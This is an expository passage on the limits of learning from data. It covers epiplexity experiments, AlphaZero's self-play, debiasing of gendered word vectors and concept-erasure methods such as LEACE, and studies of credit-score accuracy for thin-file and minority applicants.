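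Computation can increase both quantities. For example, cryptographers believe a program can stretch a secret 256-bit key into a million bits that no feasible test can distinguish from coin tosses. The output has at most 256 bits of ordinary entropy, because the key determines all of it, but it has nearly a million bits for an observer with limited time and no key. This program adds only noise, but other computations create learnable structure.

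To measure epiplexity, the researchers trained neural networks and recorded how the average surprise fell during training. The area between the resulting curve and its final level gives a rough estimate. A long, slow fall indicates that the network is learning a lot of structure, while a curve that stays flat or drops at once and then levels off indicates that it is learning very little. The researchers also used a slower, more rigorous method that counts the bits needed to reconstruct the trained network. The two methods ranked datasets in mostly the same order.

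Their clearest experiment used cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits can specify any such rule. The researchers started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained networks to predict the result. With rule 15, the networks learned everything almost immediately. With rule 30, they made no progress because the output looked like pure noise. With rule 54, they kept improving throughout training and the measured epiplexity was high, which means an eight-bit rule had produced data with far more than eight bits of structure for a network to learn.

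The researchers tested the effect of order with chess records. They trained some networks on the moves followed by the final position, and others on the final position followed by the moves. Working out the moves from the position is harder, and the networks that had to do it had higher epiplexity. After further training, both kinds solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those trained in the harder order were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

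Predicting data can require a model to learn computations that the process generating the data never performed. A novelist can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to solve the crime. In one test, Finzi and colleagues generated outputs from random bits, hid some of the bits, and trained networks to predict the outputs. The networks learned to account for every possible value of the hidden bits, which the program that generated the data never needed to do. The computation required grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits.

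These experiments are good evidence that computation can give a limited learner something valuable. Epiplexity should still be interpreted with some caution, partly because it depends heavily on the observer. In another experiment with rule 54, a network that could work through the intermediate steps suddenly did better once it had enough computing power, and the measured epiplexity dropped, probably because the network had found the simple rule. Some of the "structure" in the data had consisted of shortcuts for observers that lacked the computing power for the full calculation. Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity measures how much structure the data contains, regardless of whether that structure is useful for a given task.

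Both quantities describe a dataset and an observer, not the world. A long, consistent chronicle of an invented country could have high epiplexity without containing a single true statement. The data processing inequality limits what a model can know about the world, and a rise in epiplexity does not raise that limit.

Usable information does refer to X, and it leads to the same conclusion about the lender from the previous section. Xu and colleagues prove that if the data are statistically independent of X, they contain no usable information about X for any set of methods V. The lender's files are the same in world A, where most rejected applicants would have repaid, as in world B, where most would have defaulted, so they contain no usable information about which world it is. Decryption, by contrast, works because the coded text already contains the message.

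The physicists Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) discuss usable information and epiplexity with approval in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, but they also hold that larger models "cannot recover information that was never recorded" by a detector. As an example of a legitimate gain, they describe a researcher adding rotated copies of galaxy images to a training set. The copies help because galaxies have no preferred orientation in the sky, and a network might otherwise need many more images to learn that. They say such additions make explicit what was already implicit in the data and in the researcher's assumptions. If an assumption is false, the added data will reinforce the mistake.

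### Practice against fixed rules

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess with no human games at all. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules and a neural network with random parameters. For any position, the network estimates how promising each move is and how the game is likely to end. Training repeated the following steps:

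1. The program plays both sides of a game. Before each move it searches ahead, using the network's estimates to decide which continuations to explore.
2. When the game ends, the rules determine the score: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. The training procedure adjusts the network so that its predictions move closer to the actual result, and its preferred moves closer to the ones the search chose.
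4. The improved network then guides the search in the next games.

The search usually finds better moves than the network would by itself, so the network has slightly better moves to imitate, and the final scores keep the process tied to real wins and losses. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was playing better than the version of Stockfish that had won the 2016 computer championship. The fully trained program played that version 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing 72. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so much of its strength came from what the network had learned about which moves to examine.

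None of this required new facts about the world. The rules of chess determine the best moves in every position, so someone who knew the rules and had unlimited computing power could work them out with certainty. If X is the set of best moves in some position and D includes the rules, then H(X | D) = 0. This means the data fully determine X, so the inequality does not rule out perfect play.

The same reasoning applies to the chess imitators. Enough games between beginners show which moves are legal and how games end. That nearly determines the rules, and the rules determine perfect play. So the models that levelled off at a rating of about 1,500 had enough information to play better, but they were trained only to predict what people would do next, and beginners often play bad moves.

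A more recent example comes from mathematics. An operator is a rule for transforming the points of a space. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space must map some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point alone, into itself. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a proof, credited to an internal version of its model Claude, that the answer is no. The proof constructs an operator with no such subspace.

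Anthropic also released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the proof has no missing steps, passes three separate checking programs and depends on only three standard axioms. The answer therefore followed from assumptions mathematicians had been using all along, but no one had found the argument.

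A proof checker doesn't test whether the formal statement matches the question people meant to ask. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces, so a proof about Banach spaces would have passed the checker without settling anything new. *Go Check Yourself* worked through the definitions and confirmed that the statement is about Hilbert spaces. Chess doesn't have this problem, because the players' goal is to win under the rules.

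Developers now train language models in a similar way, on mathematics and code that a program can check. Li and colleagues, whose proof of the inequality appears in the previous section, count such checks as an external signal. This is right for a learner with limited computing power, which gets information from each result that it could not have worked out itself. An observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from the result, because the axioms and the code already determine it.

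### Consequences and contingent facts

Whether a model can surpass its data depends on the question. A useful test is whether unlimited computing time could answer the question without new observations. It could find the best move in a chess position, prove a theorem from given axioms or name the city where Ada's employer is based. But no amount of computing would reveal whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. Repayment is a contingent fact, meaning that the rules and records allow either outcome, so somebody has to observe it.

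Many practical questions can be partly answered by analyzing existing data further, but answering the rest requires new data. Comparing the two loan officers' files ruled out world A without any new loans. This conclusion followed from data the lender already had, though an analyst could easily have missed it. A range from 58 to 78 percent remains, and more computing won't narrow it. Grosso and colleagues describe the same situation in cosmology, where different combinations of physical constants would produce nearly identical observations, and only a different kind of measurement can tell them apart.

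With a language model it is harder to know where the consequences end, because its training text covers so much. Asked about the lender's rejected applicants, a model might draw on published experiments like the ones in Spain and South Africa. These would be evidence from outside the lender's files, relevant to the extent that this lender resembles the ones studied. The two experiments had very different results, so the model would still have to guess which experiment's lender this one is more like.

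Practice cannot replace observation here either. AlphaZero could learn from games against itself because a computer can reproduce the rules of chess exactly, but no one can reproduce the borrowers' behaviour exactly. A programmer could write a simulation of them and let a program practise lending for millions of rounds, but the program would learn only what the programmer had assumed. If the simulated applicants repaid 90 percent of the time, the program would learn an excellent policy for world A, but in world B the lender would lose money on most of the extra loans.

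## What happened when gender bias was removed from word vectors?

The lender's files in the last two sections held too little information, whereas word vectors hold associations between gender and occupation that many of their users do not want. In 2016 researchers removed these associations, completely by one measure, but in 2019 other researchers found that most of them remained. Language models carry similar stereotypes, but word vectors are simple enough for researchers to see exactly what a fix removed and what it left.

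### How a word vector picks up gender

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a popular set with 300 numbers for each of 3 million English words and phrases. The program word2vec had computed them from Google News articles, based only on which words occur near each other. Words that appear near the same words get similar vectors. To compare two words, researchers scale both vectors to length 1, multiply the matching numbers and add the products. The result, called the cosine similarity, is 1 for identical vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles.

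Differences between vectors also carry meaning. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so a program can solve the puzzle "man is to king as woman is to what?" by arithmetic. The same arithmetic gives "homemaker" as the answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?"

Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", since people often don't state the gender they expect. Simple counts of word pairs would therefore not link "nurse" with women. The vector for "nurse" is still closer to "she" than to "he", because it reflects all the contexts in which the word appears.

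To measure the problem, the researchers generated 150 pairs of words related in the same way as "she" and "he", and had ten American crowd workers judge each pair. At least half the workers considered 29 pairs stereotyped, such as sewing and carpentry, and 72 appropriate, such as queen and king.

### Hard debiasing

The researchers' main remedy, hard debiasing, edits the finished vectors in three steps.

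1. *Find a gender direction.* Take ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtract one vector from the other in each pair. Then compute the single direction g, with length 1, that best accounts for the ten differences. One pair would be unreliable, since "man", for example, is also a verb.
2. *Neutralise.* For every word w that is not gendered by definition, subtract the part that lies along g and rescale the rest to length 1: w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖.
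3. *Equalise.* For each gendered pair, average the parts that lie outside g and give both words that average. Then set their parts along g to be equal and opposite.

To see the effect in a toy example, suppose each word has three numbers. The first is its position along the gender direction. The second is positive for words that appear in articles about care and offices, and negative for words that appear in articles about ships and sport. The third covers everything else.

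| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| she | (0.48, 0.36, 0.80) | (0.60, 0, 0.80) |
| he | (−0.48, −0.36, 0.80) | (−0.60, 0, 0.80) |
| nurse | (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.80, 0.60) |
| receptionist | (0.60, 0.48, 0.64) | (0, 0.60, 0.80) |
| captain | (−0.60, −0.64, 0.48) | (0, −0.80, 0.60) |

Before the fix, "nurse" has a similarity of 0.90 with "she" and −0.13 with "he". Neutralising alone changes these to 0.77 and 0.19, and equalising brings both to 0.48. "Captain" also ends up at 0.48 with each pronoun. But "nurse" still has a similarity of 0.96 with "receptionist", down from 0.97, and is still far from "captain", at −0.28. Similarities between the occupations still separate the stereotypically female words from the male one as well as similarities with "she" and "he" did before the fix.

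Hard debiasing of the real vectors cut the share of stereotyped analogies from 19 to 6 percent. The result for the female counterpart of "doctor" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by less than half a point.

Gender could also affect how neutral words relate to each other, which Bolukbasi and colleagues called indirect bias. In the original vectors, "receptionist" and "waitress" were among the five occupations that leaned most towards "softball" rather than "football". After the fix, "infielder" and "major leaguer" moved up, and "receptionist" and "waitress" dropped out of the top five. The researchers found this promising but had no reliable way to measure indirect bias across the vocabulary.

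### The Gonen and Goldberg experiments

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, made that measurement for two sets of debiased vectors. One set came from hard debiasing. The other, GN-GloVe, came from a method that Zhao and colleagues published in 2018. During training, it pushes gender information into the last number of each vector, so that users can drop that number afterwards. Gonen and Goldberg left out words that the two methods' own lists marked as gendered, such as "mother" and "queen". They labelled each remaining word male or female by its projection on the difference between "he" and "she" in the vectors without debiasing, then tested whether the debiased vectors still revealed the label.

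For the clustering test, they took the 500 most male and 500 most female words and used a standard algorithm to sort them into two groups by similarity alone. For the classifier test, they took the 5,000 most gendered words, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and used it to label the other 4,000. They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and correlated this number with the word's original lean.

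| Test | Hard debiasing, before | After | GN-GloVe, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Words the classifier labels correctly | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would give about 50 percent in the first two rows. In another test, female first names were still closer than male names to words about family and the arts, while male names were closer to words about careers, mathematics and science. These differences were statistically significant for both sets of vectors, though the difference between arts and science was only barely significant for hard debiasing.

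GN-GloVe intervenes during training, so its results count against the idea that debiasing failed because it came too late. Gonen and Goldberg consider training the right stage to intervene, but they attribute the failure to the definition of bias that both methods used.

### Why the measure improved

Both methods defined a word's bias as its projection on the gender direction and were designed to shrink that projection. After neutralising, the projection (w·g) is zero for every neutral word, whatever else its vector contains, so measuring the projection again confirms only that the subtraction worked.

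The fall in stereotyped analogies was almost as automatic. The test picks out pairs of words whose vectors differ in the same direction as "she" minus "he". After equalising, "she" minus "he" lies exactly along g, and the difference between two neutral words has no component along g. The pair sewing and carpentry therefore could not come up again, even if their vectors still differed in all the other ways that had made one seem female and the other male.

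The similarities among neutral words barely moved because the gender direction had contributed so little to them. The similarity of two words splits into two parts:

w·v = (w·g)(v·g) + (the part outside g)

Across 327 occupations, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average projection of 0.08 onto the gender direction, ignoring sign. The gender direction therefore contributes only about 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 to the similarity between two typical occupations. Even for two words with projections of 0.3, it would contribute only 0.09. The projection is a good indicator of which words are gendered, but most of their similarity to each other comes from the rest of the vector.

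### Do the words cluster because of their meaning?

One objection is that "nurse" should be near "caregiver" whatever anyone thinks about gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues made a similar point, noting that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are similar for other reasons. The most female words in the clustering test included "mums", "bra" and "breastfeeding", which the lists of gendered words had missed, and the most male ones included "rookie" and "training camp". An algorithm should group "bra" with "breastfeeding", so part of the 92.5 percent reflects ordinary meaning.

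The objection is strongest against the neighbour test. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) observe in *Null It Out* that "chemist" may keep male-leaning neighbours simply because it belongs near other scientific professions, many of which originally leaned male. No method could bring that correlation to zero without moving the words for scientific professions apart. The objection is weaker against the clustering test, because words can keep their meanings without the whole vocabulary splitting into a male half and a female half. Ravfogel and colleagues' method, described below, removed those two clusters while keeping words near others of similar meaning.

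Another objection to debiasing is that the vectors are accurate. Gonen and Goldberg cite 2017 work by Caliskan and colleagues, which found that the gender lean of occupation words tracks the real shares of men and women in those occupations. Whether this skew is a fault depends on how the vectors are used. For a historian studying how newspapers wrote about work, debiasing would destroy the evidence.

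Bolukbasi and colleagues worried that gender bias in word vectors could distort search results. They imagine a search for computer science doctoral students that finds two web pages, identical except that one student is called John and the other Mary. A search engine that relies on the vectors could rank John's page higher because the vectors link men with computing. That link may be true on average, but it does not help here, since both pages already state that the person is a doctoral student.

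Gonen and Goldberg were concerned that a program that screens résumés could learn to favour words with a male lean. They did not build such a program, so their experiments show that it would have the information it needs to do this, but not how much harm it would do.

### Removing everything a linear classifier can find

Ravfogel and colleagues replaced the hand-picked direction with directions learned from data. They labelled 7,500 male-leaning, 7,500 female-leaning and 7,500 neutral words and trained a linear classifier, which adds up a vector's numbers with fixed weights and compares the totals. They then deleted the directions that the classifier used, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this 35 times. The results on vectors from GloVe, another widely used algorithm, were much better:

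- A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male from female words fell from 100 to 49.3 percent.
- The overlap between clusters and gender fell from 100 to 0.31 percent, on a scale where 0 means no relation.
- The associations between first names and careers, mathematics or science were no longer significant.
- The correlation with neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

Learning which directions to remove mattered more than removing many of them. A linear classifier was right 54.4 percent of the time after ten learned directions were removed, compared with 80.7 percent when the ten directions came from word pairs such as "she" and "he".

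A small neural network could still recover a word's gender 85.0 percent of the time. The kind of classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance on the same vectors, so their classifier test alone would have suggested that the information was gone. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, got similar protection by deleting just one direction, the line between the average male vector and the average female vector, but a nonlinear classifier still reached 81.6 percent accuracy.

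Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly what linear protection requires. Let X be the vectors and Z the group labels. They prove that these statements are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of Z from X has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. (A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions; squared error and the usual training loss for classifiers are both convex.)
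- Every group has the same average vector: E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every group i.
- Every number in X has zero covariance with every label in Z.

Under a convex loss, if all groups have the same average vector, a linear predictor can't do better than giving the same answer every time. Its average output for a group equals its output at the group's average vector, so its average output is the same for every group. Varying predictions around that average within a group can't lower the expected loss.

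LEACE reaches this state with the formula

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

W rescales the data so that all directions vary equally and independently, P picks out the directions that vary with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. This edit changes the vectors least on average among all edits that multiply by a fixed matrix, add a constant, and achieve the guarantee. For two groups, it removes only one direction.

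An experiment with language models shows that such methods do remove information. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) at every layer of LLaMA 7B, a model from Meta, and its average error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing the same number of random directions had no effect.

The guarantee covers only linear predictors and the data used to compute the edit, and it does not automatically extend to new data. Suppose that half the female words have the value −1, the other half have +1, and all the male words have 0. Both groups average 0, so a fitted straight line is flat and does not help distinguish them, but the rule "male if the value is near zero" classifies every word correctly. Even a single cut-off set by hand at 0.5 would classify three quarters of the words correctly if the groups were equally large, because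 the theorem is about convex losses and does not limit the number of correct answers.

### Nonlinear erasure and its price

Complete erasure would be very useful because, by the data processing inequality, no later program could recover gender from the edited vectors alone. Belrose and colleagues conjectured that nobody can hide gender from every nonlinear method without damaging the vectors, unless they know in detail how the data were generated.

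Recent work has come closer than that conjecture might suggest. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for a projection that makes the groups match in their whole distributions as well as their averages. The rule in the example above would then fail, because values of −1 and +1 do not have the same distribution as a row of zeros.

Most recent tests use short online biographies, which a language model turns into vectors. Researchers try to erase the person's gender from the vectors while keeping the profession, one of 28. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found that on this and two similar tasks, gender or race could still be recovered at 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after using the best earlier method. Their own method brought recovery close to chance by gradually reducing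 every kind of statistical dependence it could detect. It lost less information about profession when the vectors came from more capable models. They take this to mean that some of the loss comes from how a model mixes gender and profession, not from a real-world link between them.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) further reduced the loss of other information. They train one network to compress each vector while penalising any dependence on gender, and a second to rebuild the original from the compressed version plus the gender label. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the compressed version is independent of gender, the compressed version contains everything in the original except gender. Training only approximates these conditions. With vectors from BERT, an early language model, classifiers recovered gender about 56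 percent of the time, roughly chance, and profession about 74 percent of the time. At a similar level of erasure, profession accuracy with Akbari and colleagues' method was 56 to 61 percent.

The proof assumes that gender is independent of everything else in the vector, and for professions it is not. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this creates a conflict even for linear erasure. Suppose that a dataset contains only nurses and surgeons, and that 80 percent of the women and 30 percent of the men are nurses. Let N be the average vector for nurses and S the average for surgeons, and suppose that within each profession women and men have the same average. Then

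women's average − men's average = (0.8N + 0.2S) − (0.3N + 0.7S) = 0.5(N − S)

Erasing gender across the whole dataset requires this difference to be zero, so N = S and a linear classifier can't tell nurses from surgeons. An engineer who wants to keep the professions apart must leave gender detectable either across the dataset or within each profession. In tests of LEACE on image data, the second kind of leak persisted in all four models tried on photographs of faces.

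This may explain an odd result in the LEACE experiments on biographies. One measure of unfairness is the gap between how often a classifier correctly recognises women and men in the same profession. Erasing gender cut this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, averaged over professions, but it rose to 0.158 when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier to the edited vectors. LEACE equalises women and men only overall, so a refitted classifier can still use differences between female and male nurses. Simai and colleagues therefore warn that erasing a concept does not guarantee fairness.

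All these methods remove information from the vectors, and they need little outside information. Bolukbasi and colleagues began with ten word pairs and 218 gendered words from dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449. This was enough to weaken an association learned from an enormous body of news, without any new articles. But removing information could not have added anything the articles left out, such as what male nurses do at work.

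## Can a better algorithm make up for thin data about some people?

Lenders often have too little information about an applicant. They know much less about someone who has held one credit card for two years than about someone with a mortgage, two car loans and several cards. Lenders call a credit report with few entries a thin file, and in the United States low-income and minority applicants have thin files more often than other applicants do. If a credit score predicts less accurately for them, the cause could be the formula, which a better algorithm might fix, or the thin files, which would need more data.

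### A score that predicts better for some groups

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tried to separate these two causes. They tested VantageScore 3.0, a credit score that many lenders use, on anonymised records of 50 million American consumers from TransUnion, one of the country's three main credit bureaus. They also used property records and a marketing database. Because credit reports do not state race, the researchers estimated from names and addresses whether each person belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. They classed mortgage applicants in the lowest quarter of estimated income as low-income.

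Rejected applicants had no mortgage to default on, the same difficulty as in the lender example. But 91 percent of them had some other credit account in the two years after applying, so Blattner and Nelson recorded whether each applicant, approved or rejected, fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line.

The substitute can be checked against approved applicants, whose mortgage outcomes are known. Of those who fell that far behind on other debts, 42 percent also became delinquent on their mortgage, compared with 4 percent of the rest. So the substitute helps a lot in predicting mortgage delinquency, but it misses about two thirds of the people who became delinquent. It also leaves out rejected applicants with no credit account at all, who probably have some of the thinnest files.

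They measured accuracy by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen applicant who did not default as safer than a randomly chosen applicant who did, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. VantageScore had an AUC of 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants, so it misranked about 14 in 100 such pairs of non-minority applicants and about 20 in 100 pairs of minority applicants. The AUC was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income ones. It was therefore 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for non-minority applicants, and 9 percent lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income ones.

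The AUC depends only on how a score ranks people within a group. Adding 20 points to every minority applicant's score would change who gets a loan, but it would leave the AUC for minority applicants at 0.805.

### Is the formula at fault, or the files?

Blattner and Nelson use *modelling bias* to mean that a formula fits one group badly, and *data bias* to mean that the records are less informative about one group. Modelling bias can arise in two ways. The link between credit history and default may differ between groups. Training a separate model for each group would fix this, but the law forbids lenders from using separate models. The formula may also fit the majority best because the majority supplied most of the training examples. The remedy in that case is to reweight the training data so that both groups count equally.

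They tried both remedies on models of their own, which they trained on about 365,000 mortgage applicants. The most accurate used XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, with 219 facts from each credit report. These are the AUCs:

| Model | Non-minority | Minority | Difference | Higher income | Low income | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 | 0.830 | 0.744 | 0.086 |
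| XGBoost, one model for all | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 | 0.891 | 0.814 | 0.077 |
| XGBoost, separate models | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 | 0.888 | 0.814 | 0.074 |
| XGBoost, reweighted data | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 | 0.888 | 0.812 | 0.076 |

Neither remedy made much difference. Separate models might have added nothing because a flexible model had already inferred each person's group, but a simple formula with 35 facts gave the same result. More likely, the groups do not need different formulas. When Blattner and Nelson trained a model on each group alone, the models used similar facts in similar ways. A missed payment, for example, is about as bad a sign for one group as for another.

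The table also shows that XGBoost raised the AUC for minority applicants from 0.774 to 0.840, which is higher than VantageScore's AUC for non-minority applicants. XGBoost raised the AUC for non-minority applicants almost as much, so the gap between the groups barely changed.

VantageScore had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on record and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. Scores were also less accurate for people with a past serious default, and minority applicants were over-represented in that group too.

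Blattner and Nelson estimated how much of the difference in accuracy between groups is accounted for by the mix of credit files in each group. They sorted applicants into nine kinds of file according to thickness, past defaults and whether the person had a mortgage. Then they calculated how large the difference would be if the score were equally accurate for both groups within each kind. By this estimate, the mix of files accounts for 46 percent of the difference for minority applicants and 53 percent for low-income applicants. They describe the calculation as back-of-the-envelope, and it can't show that giving someone a thicker file would make that person's score more accurate.

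The other half is harder to explain. Most of it comes from people with no default on record. Among those with thin but clean files, the AUC was 0.827 for non-minority applicants and 0.752 for minority applicants. Adding data on payday loans, which minority borrowers may use more often and which do not reach the main bureaus' records, did not shrink the difference. Blattner and Nelson suggest, with some indirect evidence, that less stable incomes may make a first default harder to predict. If they are right, a longer credit history would not help much with this half, though information about a person's job or savings might.

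### What equal precision would change

A less accurate credit score matters only if it changes who gets a loan. Blattner and Nelson built a model of a mortgage lender to estimate this effect. The lender in the model cannot see an applicant's true risk. It estimates that risk from two noisy signals, the credit score and a combination of everything else in the application, and approves anyone whose estimated risk is low enough.

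Fitting the model required knowing how risky the narrowly approved applicants were. The study estimated this using the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law under which federal examiners regularly check whether banks lend enough in poorer areas. Banks approve more applicants there shortly before an examination, so the default rate on the additional loans shows how risky those borderline applicants are. This provides roughly the same information as the 50 test loans in the lender example, without an experiment.

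In the fitted model, the noise in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores. Blattner and Nelson reduced the noise for minority applicants to the level for other applicants and recalculated the lender's decisions. The approval rate for minority applicants rose from 37.4 to 45.4 percent. The rate for non-minority applicants was 54.5 percent, so the gap shrank from 17.1 to 9.1 percentage points.

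For low-income applicants, the same change narrowed the difference only from 17.8 to 17.0 points. More precise scores helped the lender recognise bad risks as well as good ones, and the rate of mistaken approvals in this group fell from 9.9 to 5.5 percent. So the paper's main claim, that equal precision could remove about half of the disparity in approvals, holds only for minority applicants.

The estimate also depends on several assumptions:

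- Risk and noise both follow bell curves.
- Lenders know how reliable each applicant's score is and allow for it.
- Competition drives lenders' expected profits to zero, and they lose 40 percent of a loan when the borrower defaults.
- Lenders change whom they approve but not the interest rates they charge.
- Applicants' true risk stays the same.

The results for low-income applicants deserve extra caution, because the bank examinations had a less clear effect on lending to them.

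The calculation doesn't specify where the extra precision would come from. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021), Blattner suggested that banks could make test loans to people with low scores, as some financial technology companies already do. Otherwise, people who can't get credit have little chance to build a record, so their files tend to stay thin.

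### A study that found the opposite

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more optimistic about algorithms and present their findings as contradicting Blattner and Nelson's. They used records of a representative panel of one million American households from Experian, another of the three bureaus. Their model combines a neural network with decision trees and uses 79 facts from credit reports, all of which the law allows in a credit score. They trained it on one quarter's data, tested it on data from two years later, and compared it with an unnamed, widely used commercial score.

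| Group | Commercial score | Albanesi and Vamossy's model |
|---|---|---|
| Non-minority | 0.864 | 0.910 |
| Minority | 0.802 | 0.881 |
| Difference | 0.062 | 0.029 |
| Top four fifths by income | 0.867 | 0.908 |
| Bottom fifth by income | 0.735 | 0.855 |
| Difference | 0.132 | 0.053 |

Albanesi and Vamossy attribute the improvement to the way their model handles thin files and past defaults. To check this, they recalculated the AUCs for minority consumers as if these consumers had the same mix of thick and thin files as everyone else. This raised the commercial score's AUC by 0.019 but their model's by only 0.004, so thin files lowered their model's AUC much less.

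Both studies found that a better algorithm makes predictions for minority borrowers more accurate, and that much the same facts predict default in every group. In both, the better algorithm removed only part of the difference between minority and other borrowers, but the studies disagree about how much. Albanesi and Vamossy found that it removed about half, while Blattner and Nelson found that it removed about a seventh.

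The two teams may disagree partly because they studied different people. Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants, while Albanesi and Vamossy studied everyone with a credit record. Albanesi and Vamossy also classified people as minority if they lived in a ZIP code where more than half the residents were Black or Hispanic. That puts some White residents of those areas in the minority group and leaves out Black and Hispanic people who live elsewhere. Settling the disagreement would require testing both models on the same people, classified the same way.

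Albanesi and Vamossy's result is consistent with the data processing inequality. Their model used the same kind of information as the commercial score, so the score must have left some of the information in the files unused. Blattner and Nelson therefore go too far when they write that the noise "cannot be fixed by more advanced prediction technology". Still, a model that predicts better from thin files does not make them as informative as thick ones, and Albanesi and Vamossy accept that new kinds of data could further improve accuracy for these groups.

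### Measuring what no algorithm can remove

Trying one algorithm after another can't establish how much of a disparity comes from the data, because the next one might do better. That requires knowing the best result any algorithm could achieve. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, work out such a limit. Let S be a person's group, X the recorded facts, Y the true outcome and Ŷ the prediction. For a chosen tolerance α, they define

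F(α) = the highest P(Ŷ = Y) that any classifier using X can reach, provided that

|P(Ŷ = ŷ | S = s, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = ŷ | S = s′, Y = y)| ≤ α

for every pair of groups s and s′, every true outcome y and every prediction ŷ. The condition limits how differently the classifier may treat people with the same true outcome. For example, among applicants who would repay, the approval rates of two groups may differ by at most α.

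*Aleatoric discrimination* is the part that comes from the data distribution, measured by F(α), the highest accuracy attainable at each level of fairness. *Epistemic discrimination* is the part that comes from choices made in building the model, measured by how far an actual model falls short of that limit.

Suppose two groups are the same size and half the people in each would repay. Each person's record contains a single clue about repayment, which is right 90 percent of the time in group A and 70 percent of the time in group B, for repayers and defaulters alike. A classifier that follows the clue is right 80 percent of the time overall. If α is 0, the classifier must have the same error rates in both groups. It can't exceed 70 percent accuracy for group B, so the most accurate option is to add errors for group A until it is also at 70 percent. F(0) is therefore 70 percent. A lender whose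 model has equal error rates but only 65 percent accuracy could gain up to 5 points from a better algorithm. It would need better records about group B to exceed 70 percent while keeping the error rates equal.

Nobody can find F(α) for real data by trying every classifier, so Wang and colleagues calculate an upper bound on it. A classifier sees only the recorded facts, so (S, Y) → X → Ŷ is a chain to which the data processing inequality applies. They derive the bound from a 1953 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which gives stronger conditions than that inequality on what such a chain can produce. On two standard datasets, one about incomes and the other about criminal reoffending, the best existing fairness methods came very close to the bound, so a better method could have improved little on them.

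They then deleted entries at random to test the effect of missing data. In the income data they erased 10 percent of the entries for men and 10, 50 or 70 percent of those for women. In the reoffending data they did the same for White and Black defendants, with the larger losses for Black defendants. They filled each blank with the most common value for that fact. As one group lost more entries, both the bound and the accuracy of a leading fairness method fell. The method could still make outcomes more equal, but only by greatly reducing overall accuracy, as in the example with one clue.

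The experiment probably overstates the damage from missing data alone. Once someone has filled a blank with a common value, an algorithm can't distinguish the guess from a real entry. Marking blanks as missing would keep that information, and the best possible classifier would do at least as well as it could with the filled-in values.

The aleatoric limit applies to one particular set of recorded facts, and recording another fact can raise it, though the name, from the Latin word for dice, can make the limit sound like a fact of nature. So when one group has many more missing entries than others, Wang and colleagues recommend collecting data rather than using a more complex model.

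### When new pictures did the work

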